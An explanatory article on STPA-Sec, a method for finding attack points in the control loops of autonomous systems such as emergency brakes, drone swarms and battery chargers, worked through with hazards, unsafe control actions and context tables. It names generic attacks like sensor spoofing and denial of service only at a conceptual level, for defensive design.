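# Finding attack points in autonomous systems by analysing their control structure

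## Control loops, their parts and the idea of attacking them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person choosing each action, such as a car that brakes by itself, a drone that patrols a fence, or a software agent that sends payments. These systems work through control loops, in which one part of the system sends commands to a machine or activity, receives information about the result, and uses it to choose the next command. Security analysis of the control structure is a method for finding the points where an attacker could misuse these loops. The analyst starts with the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, works back to the commands that could cause them, and then looks for places where someone could interfere with those commands or the information they depend on. The best-known version is STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson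 of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2013 as an extension of an existing method for preventing accidents.

### The parts of a loop

An automatic emergency brake is a simple example of a complete control loop. A radar and a camera at the front of the car measure the distance to any obstacle ahead and how fast it is shrinking, while wheel sensors measure the car's own speed. These readings are the feedback, the information about the state of the thing under control that returns to the controller. The controller, here a small computer, decides which commands to send. It holds a process model, an internal representation of that state, which here consists of stored values for the car's speed, the gap, the closing rate and whether the driver is already braking. A rule called the control algorithm turns those values into a decision. If the car would reach the obstacle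 before it could stop, the controller sends a command (also called a "control action") to brake. The actuator, a hydraulic unit, converts the command into pressure on the brake pads, which slow the moving car, the controlled process. The sensors then measure the lower speed, the controller updates its stored values, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a means of observing it, and a model of it. A thermostat's model needs little more than the current and set temperatures, whereas a model for air traffic control needs a great many variables. In either case, the control algorithm computes its actions from the model alone. If the model in a car's automatic braking system contains a longer gap to an obstacle than the real one, the car can hit the obstacle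 without braking, even though the controller works exactly as its designers specified. An attacker can therefore prevent braking by falsifying the reading of the gap, without tampering with the brake.

### Loops stacked on loops

A brake controller usually works under other controllers. In a driverless taxi, it receives commands from a planner, the software that picks a path and a speed, and sends back the car's actual speed and position. The operator, the company that runs the taxis, supervises the planner. Its control room decides which streets the cars may serve and when to take one off the road, and the company receives alerts and trip records. A regulator oversees the operator by issuing permits and rules, and receives incident reports.

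So the planner is both a controller of the level below it and a controlled process for the level above. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches the accident-prevention method behind STPA-Sec, describe an airliner's automation in the same way, since it takes commands from the flight crew and gives commands to the engines and brakes. They draw all of a system's controllers and controlled processes in one diagram, the control structure, with commands running downward and feedback running upward.

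Every controller in that diagram has a process model, including the human ones. In one of Leveson's examples, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and how well they know their procedures. The regulator's model of the taxi fleet comes from incident reports, and if the operator or an intruder falsifies them, the regulator leaves in force a permit it would otherwise withdraw. Errors can also come from the people who build a system. Leveson recounts the loss of a Milstar military satellite and its launch rocket, whose attitude-control software read its figures from a load tape containing a typing error. The tape was in effect part of the software's process model. Nobody caught the error, because each group of developers assumed that another was testing with the real tape. A saboteur with access to the tape could have introduced the same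 error on purpose.

The loops run at very different speeds. The emergency brake's loop takes a fraction of a second, while Leveson notes that a new safety standard can take years. A common remedy for such lags is to give authority to lower levels, which get their information sooner. The emergency brake, for example, is allowed to act without the driver's consent because the driver would react too late.

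### What changes when software takes over

When controls were mechanical and operators stood next to the machine, they got much of their feedback without anyone having to design it. Leveson, following Cook, mentions vibration, sound and heat, and describes a gauge in the cab of a train. Its flickering needle showed that the engine valves were opening and closing, that the gauge was connected and that the needle was free to move. Electrical controls let operators sit farther away, so designers had to decide in advance what the operators would need to see. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, when it had not. The signal showed that the valve had power, not what position it was in.

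Computers carried this further, which matters for security. A human driver who sees an empty road has reason to doubt a collision warning, but a brake controller whose only sensor is a radar cannot check the radar's reading. An attacker therefore has to falsify only one source, whereas deceiving a person would mean falsifying several. Designers can restore some of these checks if they think to do so, for instance by adding a camera and having the software compare its readings with the radar's.

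The other change is speed. An old railway signal had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable snapped. Leveson calls this a passive control, since it protects people simply by being there. An active control, such as the emergency brake, has to detect a danger, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. An attacker can interfere with any of these stages. The brake is useful because it acts faster than the driver, but this also means it carries out a false command before the driver can countermand it.

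### From an accident model to a security method

Accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Removing any one link would prevent the injury. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argues that new technology had changed how accidents happen, and that explanations had to change with it. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents by constraints on the system's behaviour that were not enforced, whether or not any component broke.

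The Mars Polar Lander makes this plausible. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. According to Leveson and Thomas, the legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software's requirements did not include it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines forty metres above the ground. Every component worked, but the process model ("landed") did not match the actual state of the spacecraft, and a chain of component failures cannot represent that mismatch.

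STAMP is a set of assumptions about what causes accidents. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure that engineers build on it to find possible accidents in advance. The same reasoning extends to security, because a forged leg signal would crash the lander in the same way as the spurious one. Young and Leveson (2013) made this extension in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, presented at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, where Leveson's keynote, *Applying Systems Thinking to Security and Safety* (2013), addressed the same theme. They developed the argument further the following year.

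### Strategy against tactics

Young and Leveson argued that security work should start from the losses and ask which states of the system make them possible, an approach they called strategy. They criticised existing practice for starting with the attack. Defenders ask who might attack, with what tools and by what route, and then put a barrier in the way. Threat modelling does this systematically by listing possible attacks on a system's components, data flows or assets. Young and Leveson called such work tactics. An attacker exploits a vulnerable state, but the system's structure allows that state to arise, and the structure is the part the defender can change.

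The emergency brake is in a vulnerable state when the car is closing on an obstacle, only braking can prevent a collision, and the brakes are off. It is also in one when the car is braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. These states can be described briefly, but the ways of causing them cannot all be listed. They include a forged radar echo, a malicious software update, a flooded data line, a bribed mechanic, and methods not yet invented. Designers know their own system far better than they know its attackers. If they guess wrong about the attackers, a defence against sophisticated intruders may still leave open a simple procedural mistake that a clumsy one can use. A constraint on the system's state protects against all these attacks, and against accidental faults as well. For example, a mechanical speed limiter could have protected the Iranian centrifuges from the Stuxnet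 worm, which damaged them, or from a programming error.

According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts draw the control structure and examine its commands in the same way whether they are analysing safety, security or privacy. They consider deliberate interference only at the end, when they list the possible causes of a dangerous command and add malicious causes to the accidental ones.

Young has kept to this position, and Comer and Young (2026) apply it in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* to an AI data centre that has to withstand a hostile state. They say that tactics start with the threat, rely on technical controls and assess design choices, whereas strategy starts with goals and losses, includes constraints on people and organisations, and guides design choices in advance.

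However, the list of vulnerable states is short because it is abstract, and it grows again at the end, when the analyst lists the causes of each dangerous command. The analyst gains an ordered list, in which every cause traces back to one of a few losses, so a reviewer can look for gaps and discard whatever leads to no loss. Young and Leveson concede that nobody can prove such a list complete.

### The adversary who searches

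One objection to treating attacks as another kind of cause is that an intelligent adversary, unlike a random fault, can choose the moment that will do the most harm. If the brake's radar and camera each give a wrong reading in one hour out of a thousand, independently, both will be wrong together in about one hour out of a million, and an engineer might reasonably accept that. But somebody who has learned to fool both at once can choose when to do it, so multiplying the two failure rates no longer shows how likely both are to be wrong together.

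Bandur, Lawford and colleagues (2023) met this difficulty when they took an existing safety argument for a coffee cup and looked for the assumptions, claims and evidence that malicious intent could affect. For example, they could no longer assume that nobody had built toxic material into the cup, which is reasonable to assume when the manufacturer means well.

Young and Leveson reply that a disturbance has the same effect on the system whatever its source, and that the defender should control the effect. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard, the safety engineer's word for a vulnerable state, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions. This definition doesn't involve probability, so the analyst of the emergency brake has to assume the lorry is close behind, however seldom there is one. Because the analysis doesn't depend on how likely faults are,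 it still applies when they aren't random.

This seems right, but somebody still has to think of the attack. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested this at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. One team used STPA-Sec to defend a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a military base under a single human supervisor. The other team attacked the swarm, using a modified form of STPA-Sec and incomplete knowledge of the design. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The teams also identified mostly the same hazards, though the defenders missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

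The attackers then devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11. Ten attacks succeeded at least in part, three of them fully. One successful attack exploited the drones' practice of automatically leaving their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous. The attackers would create something ambiguous in one place and enter at another, and the defenders had no countermeasure. Disguising the intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders had chosen to identify their own side with visual tags.

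The exercise supported the part of Young and Leveson's argument about states fairly well, since two opposed teams, one with only partial information, arrived at nearly the same short list. The problems arose in the last step, which deals with intent. It is hard to say how far the method was to blame, because this was a single exercise and no team defended the base using a different method. Some outcomes also remained open. Walsh and colleagues concluded only that someone would have to test in practice whether printed patterns might hide a person from the drones' image-recognition model.

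### Attack vectors and the four steps

Here, an attack vector means a point in the control loop plus a way of interfering there. In everyday security language, the term means the attacker's way in, such as a phishing email or a stolen password. The point may be the path that carries commands, the actuator, the controlled process, a sensor, the path that carries feedback, or the controller with its algorithm and process model. The attacker may interfere by injecting a false message, or by altering, delaying or blocking a true one. Two examples of attack vectors are a delay on the line from the brake controller to the hydraulic unit and false echoes sent into the radar. Neither example specifies how the attacker gained access or whether the interference causes harm. The brake delay is harmless on an empty road but may kill someone at a crossing. An attack scenario describes how the interference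 produces a dangerous command or stops a correct one from taking effect.

The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst names the losses and the hazards that lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the control structure. Third, the analyst searches that structure for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a given context when a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them for the wrong duration. Fourth, the analyst traces the control loop from each unsafe control action to look for attack vectors and other causes that could produce it, or that could keep a correct command from taking effect.

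## Drawing the control structure and finding the commands that can cause a loss

To find the losses, an analyst asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value and what losing it would mean. With an automatic emergency brake, passengers and passers-by value their lives, owners value their cars, and a taxi company also values completed trips. The losses are therefore injury or death, damage to property, and a failed trip. Leveson and Thomas keep components and causes off this list. An analyst who wrote "brake failure" on it would look for failures and could miss collisions in which the brake works perfectly. Stakeholders may also rank the losses, and the ranking then applies to all the results of the analysis.

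### The braking example

The figures in this example are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements of a real car. The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. After a command to brake, the hydraulic unit takes 0.2 s to build up pressure, and the car then slows at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance it covers during the lag plus the distance it covers while slowing:

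20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 4 + 25 = 29 m

The controller commands braking when the gap has shrunk to 34 m, so the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

Braking can also cause a collision. Suppose another car follows 15 m behind at the same speed, its driver takes 1 s to react, and it then brakes equally hard. Both cars need 25 m to stop once they start braking, but the follower first travels 20 m while its driver reacts. Because the gap is only 15 m, it hits the car in front while moving 8 m/s faster. Emergency braking avoids a worse collision if there is an obstacle ahead, but on a clear road it causes an accident without preventing one.

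### Hazards and constraints

A hazard has to be something the designers can prevent. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. A car's designers likewise have no say in how closely other people follow it, though they do decide how sharply it slows. The braking example has three hazards:

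- **Too close ahead:** the car is closing on an obstacle and has less room than it needs to stop.
- **Too close behind:** the car slows so sharply that the vehicle following it has less room than it needs.
- **Stranded:** the car stands in a traffic lane although the way ahead is clear.

Each can lead to all three losses in the worst case, since even a stranded car may have a lorry coming up behind it. With the numbers above, the car is too close to the vehicle ahead when the gap is under 29 m, and full braking makes it too close to the vehicle behind if that vehicle is within 20 m.

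"The car is moving" is a poor hazard because cars are supposed to move. "The car is in an unsafe state" is also poor because it is too vague to test a command against. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing at most about seven to ten hazards and splitting them up later if necessary.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. The first hazard gives the constraint that the car must always keep enough room to stop. Other constraints cover what happens once a hazard exists. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car cannot stop in time, but it can brake over the last 16 m and reach the pedestrian at 12 m/s. A car without room to stop must therefore detect this and slow down as much as it can. An analyst who wrote down only the first constraint might accept a controller that does not brake when a collision is certain.

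*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to an emergency brake with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One of its five constraints requires the car to brake within a set time once the nearest object in front is within a set distance, which is precise enough to test. The paper's simulator calculates the braking from the positions the sensors report and again from the true positions, then compares the results. Leveson and Thomas would probably object that the constraint already specifies the solution, braking. This hardly matters for a device that can only brake, but for a whole car it would rule out steering round the obstacle.

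### Asking the people who run the mission

The possible losses in a military mission are harder to guess than those of a braking car. Mission Aware, a research project with funding from the US Department of Defense, set out to obtain them from the people involved. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017) write in *Security Engineering* that the main goal of the work is to provide tools that help decision-makers compare the value of different defences. One test case was a small reconnaissance drone.

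Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, brought together two commanders, two designers of the drone and an analyst for a structured discussion that they call the War Room. The group first agreed on a description of the mission and the drone's part in it. The commanders then defined success as a clear, continuous video of the area, whatever it showed, and failure as missing a real threat. They also listed the outcomes they would not accept. Next, the analyst asked what the others would do if various things went wrong. The commanders said that without video the mission would fail and they would have to get the information another way, perhaps by sending soldiers. The designers thought the mission might survive the loss of satellite positioning, because the drone could fall back on inertial navigation, which works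 out the drone's position from its movements.

The highest-ranking loss was that of people or equipment elsewhere, caused by missing or wrong information from the drone. Loss of classified technology came second, and harm from losing control of the drone third. Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) explain in *MISSION AWARE* that the drone was small and carried little of strategic value, so its capture mattered little if it had already relayed its pictures.

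This ranking changes where the analyst looks for attack points. Carter and colleagues divided the system into five levels: the mission plan, the operator, the autopilot, the servos and camera, and the physical environment. One top-level command designates the area of interest. If the planner designates the wrong area, the drone can fly perfectly and still bring back nothing useful, so an attacker who can tamper with the planner's order can make the mission fail without touching the drone. At the lower levels, the ranking led them to give top priority to the integrity of the video.

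However, the answers depend on who takes part and what the analyst asks. Bakirtzis and colleagues, writing about the same type of mission, count satellite positioning among the critical components because commanders need to know where the pictures come from. Both views are reasonable, but they would lead to different spending on defences. The participants in that study were groups "acting as" commanders, designers and analysts, which suggests that at least some of it was role play. Horowitz and colleagues worked with a highly simplified emulation while they waited for data on the real weapon system their tools were meant for.

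### Choosing what to draw

The smallest usable control structure has one controller, one command and one controlled process. An analyst can start with just the emergency brake's own loop, then add the driver, because the driver can also brake and switch the emergency brake off.

Beyond this, the level of detail is a matter of judgement. Leveson and Thomas start with a coarse diagram and refine it. They treat two or three pilots as one flight crew, and begin with a command such as "climb" rather than every lever in the cockpit. A command to a remotely piloted aircraft may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter and a satellite, but the first diagram needs only one arrow from pilot to aircraft. Diemert and Weber (2023) note in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* that many published examples leave out sensors and actuators.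 A workable rule is to add detail when it changes who can command what, or what information a controller can receive.

Shimizu and colleagues used as few components as possible and drew the sensors and the brake computer as one box. This did little harm in their study, which dealt with external attacks on the sensors, such as radar jamming. But their diagram has no arrow between the radar and the computer, so nothing in it would prompt an analyst to ask about the cable connecting them.

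Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In their main example, an aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must be able to detect a skid, which requires the wheel speeds. The same reasoning shows that the car's brake controller lacks feedback. To avoid braking suddenly and needlessly in front of a close follower, it must detect whether a vehicle is behind, but its radar and camera both point forwards. The analyst has found this gap before considering any attack, and the designers can now add a rear sensor or accept that the controller will brake without this information.

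Leveson and Thomas insist that the control structure is a functional model, in which an arrow carries a label such as "brake" or "wheel speed" and not "data" or "shared bus". People who come from network security often mistakenly draw the network instead, connecting the brake computer, a gateway and the hydraulic unit with lines that carry the network's name. The command to brake, the wheel speeds and the workshop's test messages all run along the same line in that drawing, so it shows no separate command to examine. It also leaves out the driver, who isn't a device on the network. In the control structure, a command arrow means only that someone can send the command. The last step of the analysis covers whether the command arrives and whether the receiver obeys it.

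### Where a learned perception component belongs

Many cars recognise pedestrians and other vehicles with a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. The network turns an image into a description such as "pedestrian, 34 m ahead", and the brake controller acts on that description. A network's place in the control structure depends on what it outputs. According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal and usually has authority over what it controls. A network that only recognises objects has no authority over the car, so it belongs on the feedback path between the camera and the brake controller. A network that takes in images and outputs braking commands is itself the controller, and the analyst may find no separate list of stored values to inspect as its process model.

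The recognition network should have its own box in the control structure. An analyst who treats it as part of the camera will think of dirty lenses and broken connections, and may overlook images that the network misreads while the camera works normally. A separate box also gives the analyst a place to attach the people who train the network and the server that delivers new versions. The control structure that Shimizu and colleagues drew has no such box, although their simulator has a separate block for object detection and their list of attacks includes printed patches that disturb it. They took those attacks from the research literature and linked them to the hazards afterwards, an approach that works for attacks that have already been published.

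Misplacing a box slightly is less serious than leaving it out. Leveson and Thomas point out that if the analyst draws a command as feedback, the search for unsafe commands will skip it, but the later search for faulty feedback will find the same scenario.

### Controllers that analysts forget

A controller missing from the diagram is hard to make up for, because the analyst tests only the commands that are drawn. Diemert and Weber found this gap in earlier methods for analysing systems that adjust themselves while running. Those methods examined the part that does the job and ignored the software that reconfigures it. But a function that adapts a vehicle's brake controller to the conditions might choose the wrong settings and leave the brake too weak. Diemert and Weber therefore draw the adjusting software as a separate controller. Besides changing the brake controller's settings, it may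 also change a sensor's sensitivity or switch off an actuator.

The same reasoning applies to anything outside the vehicle that can change its behaviour. Four such parties are easy to overlook in a driverless taxi:

| Party | What it sends | A case that could lead to a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Orders to stop or proceed | The operator sends "proceed" while a pedestrian is crossing |
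| Update server | New software and settings | The server installs settings for a lighter model, so the taxi brakes too late |
| Map supplier | Road layout, speed limits, fixed structures | The map has an overhead sign where a lorry is standing, and the software discounts the radar echo |
| Maintenance tool | Calibration and test commands | The tool releases the brake pressure while the taxi is moving |

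They are easy to forget because they rarely act, belong to other companies, or connect only in the workshop. The map supplier isn't strictly a controller, because it supplies information but has no authority over the taxi. It still needs an arrow, which Leveson and Thomas allow for information that is neither a command nor feedback.

If the maintenance tool isn't on the diagram, the analyst may carefully examine every command from the brake controller but never ask whether the hydraulic unit accepts pressure-release commands from other sources. Releasing the pressure is a normal step when a mechanic removes air from the brake lines, but it is dangerous on the road. The analyst can check for such omissions by asking, for every controller, sensor and actuator, who or what can change its settings or send it commands.

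### Mapping functions onto components

A functional diagram is deliberately silent about cables and computers, but an attacker has to get in through one of them. Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017), in *STPA-SafeSec*, deal with this by using two layers. The control layer is the functional diagram, and the component layer contains the physical devices and networks that implement it. The analyst links every box and arrow in the control layer to the components that it depends on. For the emergency brake, part of the mapping might look like this:

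| Control layer | Component layer |
|---|---|
| Command "brake" | Brake computer, vehicle network, hydraulic unit |
| Feedback "gap" | Radar, camera, recognition software, vehicle network |
| Feedback "speed" | Wheel sensors, hydraulic unit's computer, vehicle network |
| Command "install software" | Update server, mobile network, modem, gateway, vehicle network |

The vehicle network appears in every row, so an intruder on it may be able to interfere with both the brake command and the speed feedback. The functional diagram shows these as separate arrows, and an analyst using it alone might expect one to reveal tampering with the other. The mapping also helps check the control layer for omissions. If the component list contains a diagnostic socket that corresponds to no box or arrow, the control diagram is probably missing the maintenance tool.

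Friedberg and colleagues applied their method to the power grid. They argue that engineers often fail to treat a computer vulnerability as critical because they don't fully understand how it affects the physical process, and that understanding this lets them choose the most effective defence. The order of work matters because an analyst who starts with the component layer is left with the network diagram's long list of devices and no way to tell which of them matter.

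Bakirtzis and colleagues make a similar connection, using a graph of the drone's losses, hazards, commands and components to trace paths from a component up to a loss. One path runs from the satellite receiver through the flight control system to the hazard of losing control over the wrong territory, and from there to the loss of classified technology. They used these paths to identify the satellite receiver, the radio and the camera as the critical subsystems. Such a path shows what would follow from an intrusion, but not whether anyone could carry one out. They matched two published vulnerabilities to the receiver, but both affect the Android operating system, and they argue only that someone could configure the drone in a way that exposed it.

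### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

With the diagram complete, the analyst tests each command against the four types of unsafe control action that Leveson and Thomas distinguish:

1. The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives the command when doing so leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
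4. The controller stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long.

The second type includes commands of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction. The fourth applies only to commands that last for some time. If the brake controller sends a continuous signal, ending it too soon is a mistake of the fourth type. If it sends separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, the same mistake is a "stop braking" command that comes too early. This belongs to the third type, but the analyst still finds it.

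For the command to brake, the table could contain these entries:

| Type | Unsafe control action by the brake controller | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not command braking while the car approaches an obstacle in its path and the driver is not braking | Too close ahead |
| Given | Commands full braking while the road ahead is clear and a vehicle is following within 20 m | Too close behind |
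| Given, too weak | Commands less than 6.7 m/s² when the obstacle is 34 m away | Too close ahead |
| Given, wrong direction | Commands braking on one side only, so that the car turns towards an obstacle beside it | Too close ahead |
| Too late | First commands braking when the gap is already under 29 m | Too close ahead |
| Stopped too soon | Ends braking while the car is still moving towards the obstacle | Too close ahead |
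| Applied too long | Keeps braking after the car has stopped and the way ahead is clear | Stranded |

The limits can be calculated. When the controller commands braking at 34 m, the car covers 4 m during the lag and has 30 m left, so it must decelerate at 20² ÷ (2 × 30), or about 6.7 m/s², or more to stop in time. If the brake works fully for one second and then releases too soon, the car is still moving at 12 m/s with 14 m to the obstacle.

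Every entry needs a controller, a type, a command, a context and a link to a hazard. People most often get the context wrong. "The brake controller commands braking, resulting in a collision" gives the outcome but not the situation, so nobody can turn it into a rule for the controller. Bakirtzis and colleagues have a similar entry for the command to move a drone's control surfaces. The danger they list for giving this command is that the drone enters an inappropriate area. Their constraint is that the surfaces shall move only on authentic commands from the flight control system. But if the flight control system has a false position, it can send an authentic command that takes the drone over enemy territory. If the entry had included the context "while the drone is flying along the edge of a forbidden area", the constraint would have had to mention the area.

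The context should also describe the actual conditions, here a clear road and a vehicle following closely, rather than what the controller believes. "Commands braking when it wrongly believes that an obstacle is ahead" already names a cause, although the search for causes comes later. An analyst who writes this may not think of an intruder who makes the controller brake in some other way.

Leveson and Thomas keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, such as a driver who could brake if the controller did not, because the safeguard may fail in the worst case. An adversary may also be able to disable the safeguard or distract the driver, which is a further reason to keep the entry.

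Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. It is hard to think of a fifth, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The analyst still has to find the contexts, though, and can overlook the follower even after working through all four types.

### Context tables

A context table is a way of finding the contexts systematically. It grew out of work by Thomas, who, as Diemert and Weber mention, formalised parts of STPA so that engineers could generate requirements with it. The analyst lists the process variables, the facts about the situation that decide whether a command is safe, and combines all their values. Two yes-or-no variables are enough for a first table for the brake:

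| Must the car brake hard to avoid an obstacle? | Is a follower too close to stop? | Hazard if the controller commands full braking | Hazard if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | None | Too close ahead |
| Yes | Yes | Too close behind | Too close ahead |
| No | No | None | None |
| No | Yes | Too close behind | None |

The second row has a hazard in both columns, so neither command is safe. The engineers can still choose the command with the less severe outcome. If the car doesn't brake, it hits the obstacle at 20 m/s. If it brakes, the follower hits it at a relative speed of 8 m/s, which is probably much less severe. The engineers can also change the design so that the situation arises less often. A car that starts to brake 71 m from the obstacle needs to decelerate at only 3 m/s², and the follower can then avoid a collision by braking harder than the car in front. This requires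 a sensor that reliably detects stationary obstacles at twice the distance. A list of unsafe control actions might not have revealed the conflict, because the two hazards would have been in different rows.

The number of rows is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so it grows quickly as variables are added. Two variables with two values each give 4 rows. A third, whether the driver is already braking, doubles that to 8. Adding the road condition (dry, wet or icy) gives 24 rows, and adding three ranges of speed gives 72. Testing each row against all four types of unsafe control action means answering 288 questions about a single command. Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 rows.

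Analysts keep the table manageable by merging rows. If the car has no reason to brake and the follower is too close to stop, hard braking is dangerous regardless of the road, the speed or what the driver's foot is doing, so one rule replaces 18 of the 72 rows. Merging is safe as long as the result is the same in every merged row. Deleting a row because the combination is rare is unsafe, because an attacker can create that combination, for example by driving close behind the car on a clear road.

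A context table is complete only for the variables in it. Without the column for the follower, the table has two rows, both look sensible, and needless braking appears harmless. The choice of variables depends on the hazards, which is one reason to settle the hazards first. Published analyses are often small enough to manage without such tables. Shimizu and colleagues found 21 unsafe control actions for their car, 14 of them involving emergency braking. They derived 15 hazard scenarios from these, then added the known attacks on each sensor to get 102 attack scenarios.

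### Unsafe commands as an attacker's goals

An accident investigator could use the table as it stands. For security, the analyst reads each entry as something a person might want to cause. Someone who wants to injure a passenger would try to prevent braking. A gang that stages accidents for insurance money would want the car to brake needlessly while the gang's own car is behind it. An extortionist might only need the brakes to stay on, since a taxi company with several hundred stranded cars has a strong reason to pay. If the company had left failed trips off its list of losses, the extortionist's attack would seem less important than it is. The two teams in the drone-swarm exercise ranked the same losses differently, so it seems wise to rank the losses a second time from the attacker's point of view.

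The context then becomes a list of what the attacker has to wait for or arrange. Withholding the brake works only when there is an obstacle in the car's path and the driver is not paying attention. Needless braking requires a vehicle following within 20 m, which is common in city traffic and easy to arrange. Keeping the brakes on requires only that the car has stopped, which every taxi does many times a day. This last attack is the least violent of the three and the easiest to time, though it may still be hard to carry out.

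Human controllers can also take unsafe control actions, and an attacker can try to induce them. For example, the driver can switch off the emergency brake, which is unsafe if an obstacle appears later in the journey. An attacker who causes a dozen false alarms in a week may persuade the driver to switch it off, and then does not need to interfere with the brake on the day of the collision. An analyst who had drawn the driver only as a safeguard would miss this attack.

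An entry in the table gives the command and the situation, but not how the attacker brings it about, for instance through a false range reading. The table also leaves out correct commands that an attacker blocks before they reach the hydraulic unit, so the analyst has to trace those through the loop as well.

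## Locating attacks on commands between the controller and the machine

In the fourth step, the analyst considers why the machine might fail to carry out each correct command and why the controller might issue a wrong one. The analyst traces a failed command forward from the controller, through the wiring and the actuator, to the machine, and traces a wrong one back into the controller's software and feedback. Leveson and Thomas add actuators and sensors to the diagram only at this point, because the earlier steps depend on which commands exist and not on how they travel.

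A command may never reach the actuator, or the actuator may receive it and respond badly or not at all. The actuator may also respond without any effect on the machine, or act when no controller has sent a command. All of these failures can happen by accident, but for security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose the command. In their aircraft example, the brake unit correctly commands braking on landing, but an adversary blocks the command with a denial-of-service attack, which typically floods a line or device with so much traffic that genuine messages do not get through.

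### Guide words for deliberate interference

Earlier descriptions of the method gave little help with deliberate causes. In *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) note that analysts can read the prompt "incorrect or no information provided" as a denial-of-service attack, but they found it useful to state this explicitly. In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) object that STPA offers no guidance on intentional causes and that STPA-Sec does not distinguish them from accidental ones.

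Schmittner and colleagues started from the standard drawing of a control loop, which has typical accidental causes written beside each part, and added malicious ones. Such prompts are called guide words. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, later used them on an autonomous boat. Applied to the emergency brake, they suggest attacks such as these:

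| Part of the loop | Guide word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller to actuator | Manufactured commands | Another device on the vehicle network sends "brake" |
| Controller to actuator | Overriding legitimate commands | A false "release" cancels a genuine "brake" |
| Controller | Manipulated control algorithm | Altered software waits until the gap is 24 m |
| Sensor to controller | Tampered or fabricated signal | The reported gap is longer than the real one |
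| Sensor to controller | Intentional congestion | Extra traffic holds up the wheel speeds |

They also added a box for a spoofed controller, which impersonates the real one and sends conflicting commands. This is useful because a control structure normally contains only the controllers its designers intended.

To test the guide words, Schmittner and colleagues took attacks that other researchers had published and checked whether the guide words would lead an analyst to them. One was Miller and Valasek's finding that devices on car networks accept commands without checking who sent them. The guide words covered all the attacks, but this is weak evidence because the people doing the matching already knew the attacks. A fairer test would give the guide words to analysts who didn't. Schmittner and colleagues also warn against treating the guide words as a complete checklist.

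Yu and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. They argue that an analyst using STPA-Sec on a cooling system examines the command "increase the water flow" but not the channel that delivers it. This seems too harsh on the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, who do ask what an adversary could do to a command on its way.

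### Commands to a car battery

Schmittner and colleagues applied the extended method to the battery management system of a hybrid car. The system has two levels. The lower controller estimates the battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature, and keeps the battery within safe limits. The upper controller plans how to use the battery, taking into account the route, traffic and electricity prices.

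One unsafe control action is a request for too much charging power, which can overheat the battery and set the car on fire. The experts who reviewed the loop found several deliberate causes. The owner of a car with a leased battery might alter the software to charge faster, without caring how long the battery lasts. A manufacturer might save money by fitting too few temperature sensors. Even if the car requests the right amount of power, someone might manipulate the communication between the car and the charger.

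In that last case, the controller works correctly, but its command passes to equipment owned by another company. According to a report on high-power charging by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, cars command the power level of fast chargers over a digital network link, whereas slower charging uses a simple electrical signal. The dissertation *Cyber Attack Prevention and Detection for Electric Vehicle Charging* warns that compromised systems could manipulate this power control and cause severe physical damage. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has found significant vulnerabilities in charging-station operators' systems, according to heise online's *BSI on the risks of public charging stations*. These sources don't establish that anyone has destroyed a battery this way. The car's own battery controller can disconnect the high-voltage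 system, so an attacker would also have to prevent it from doing so in time.

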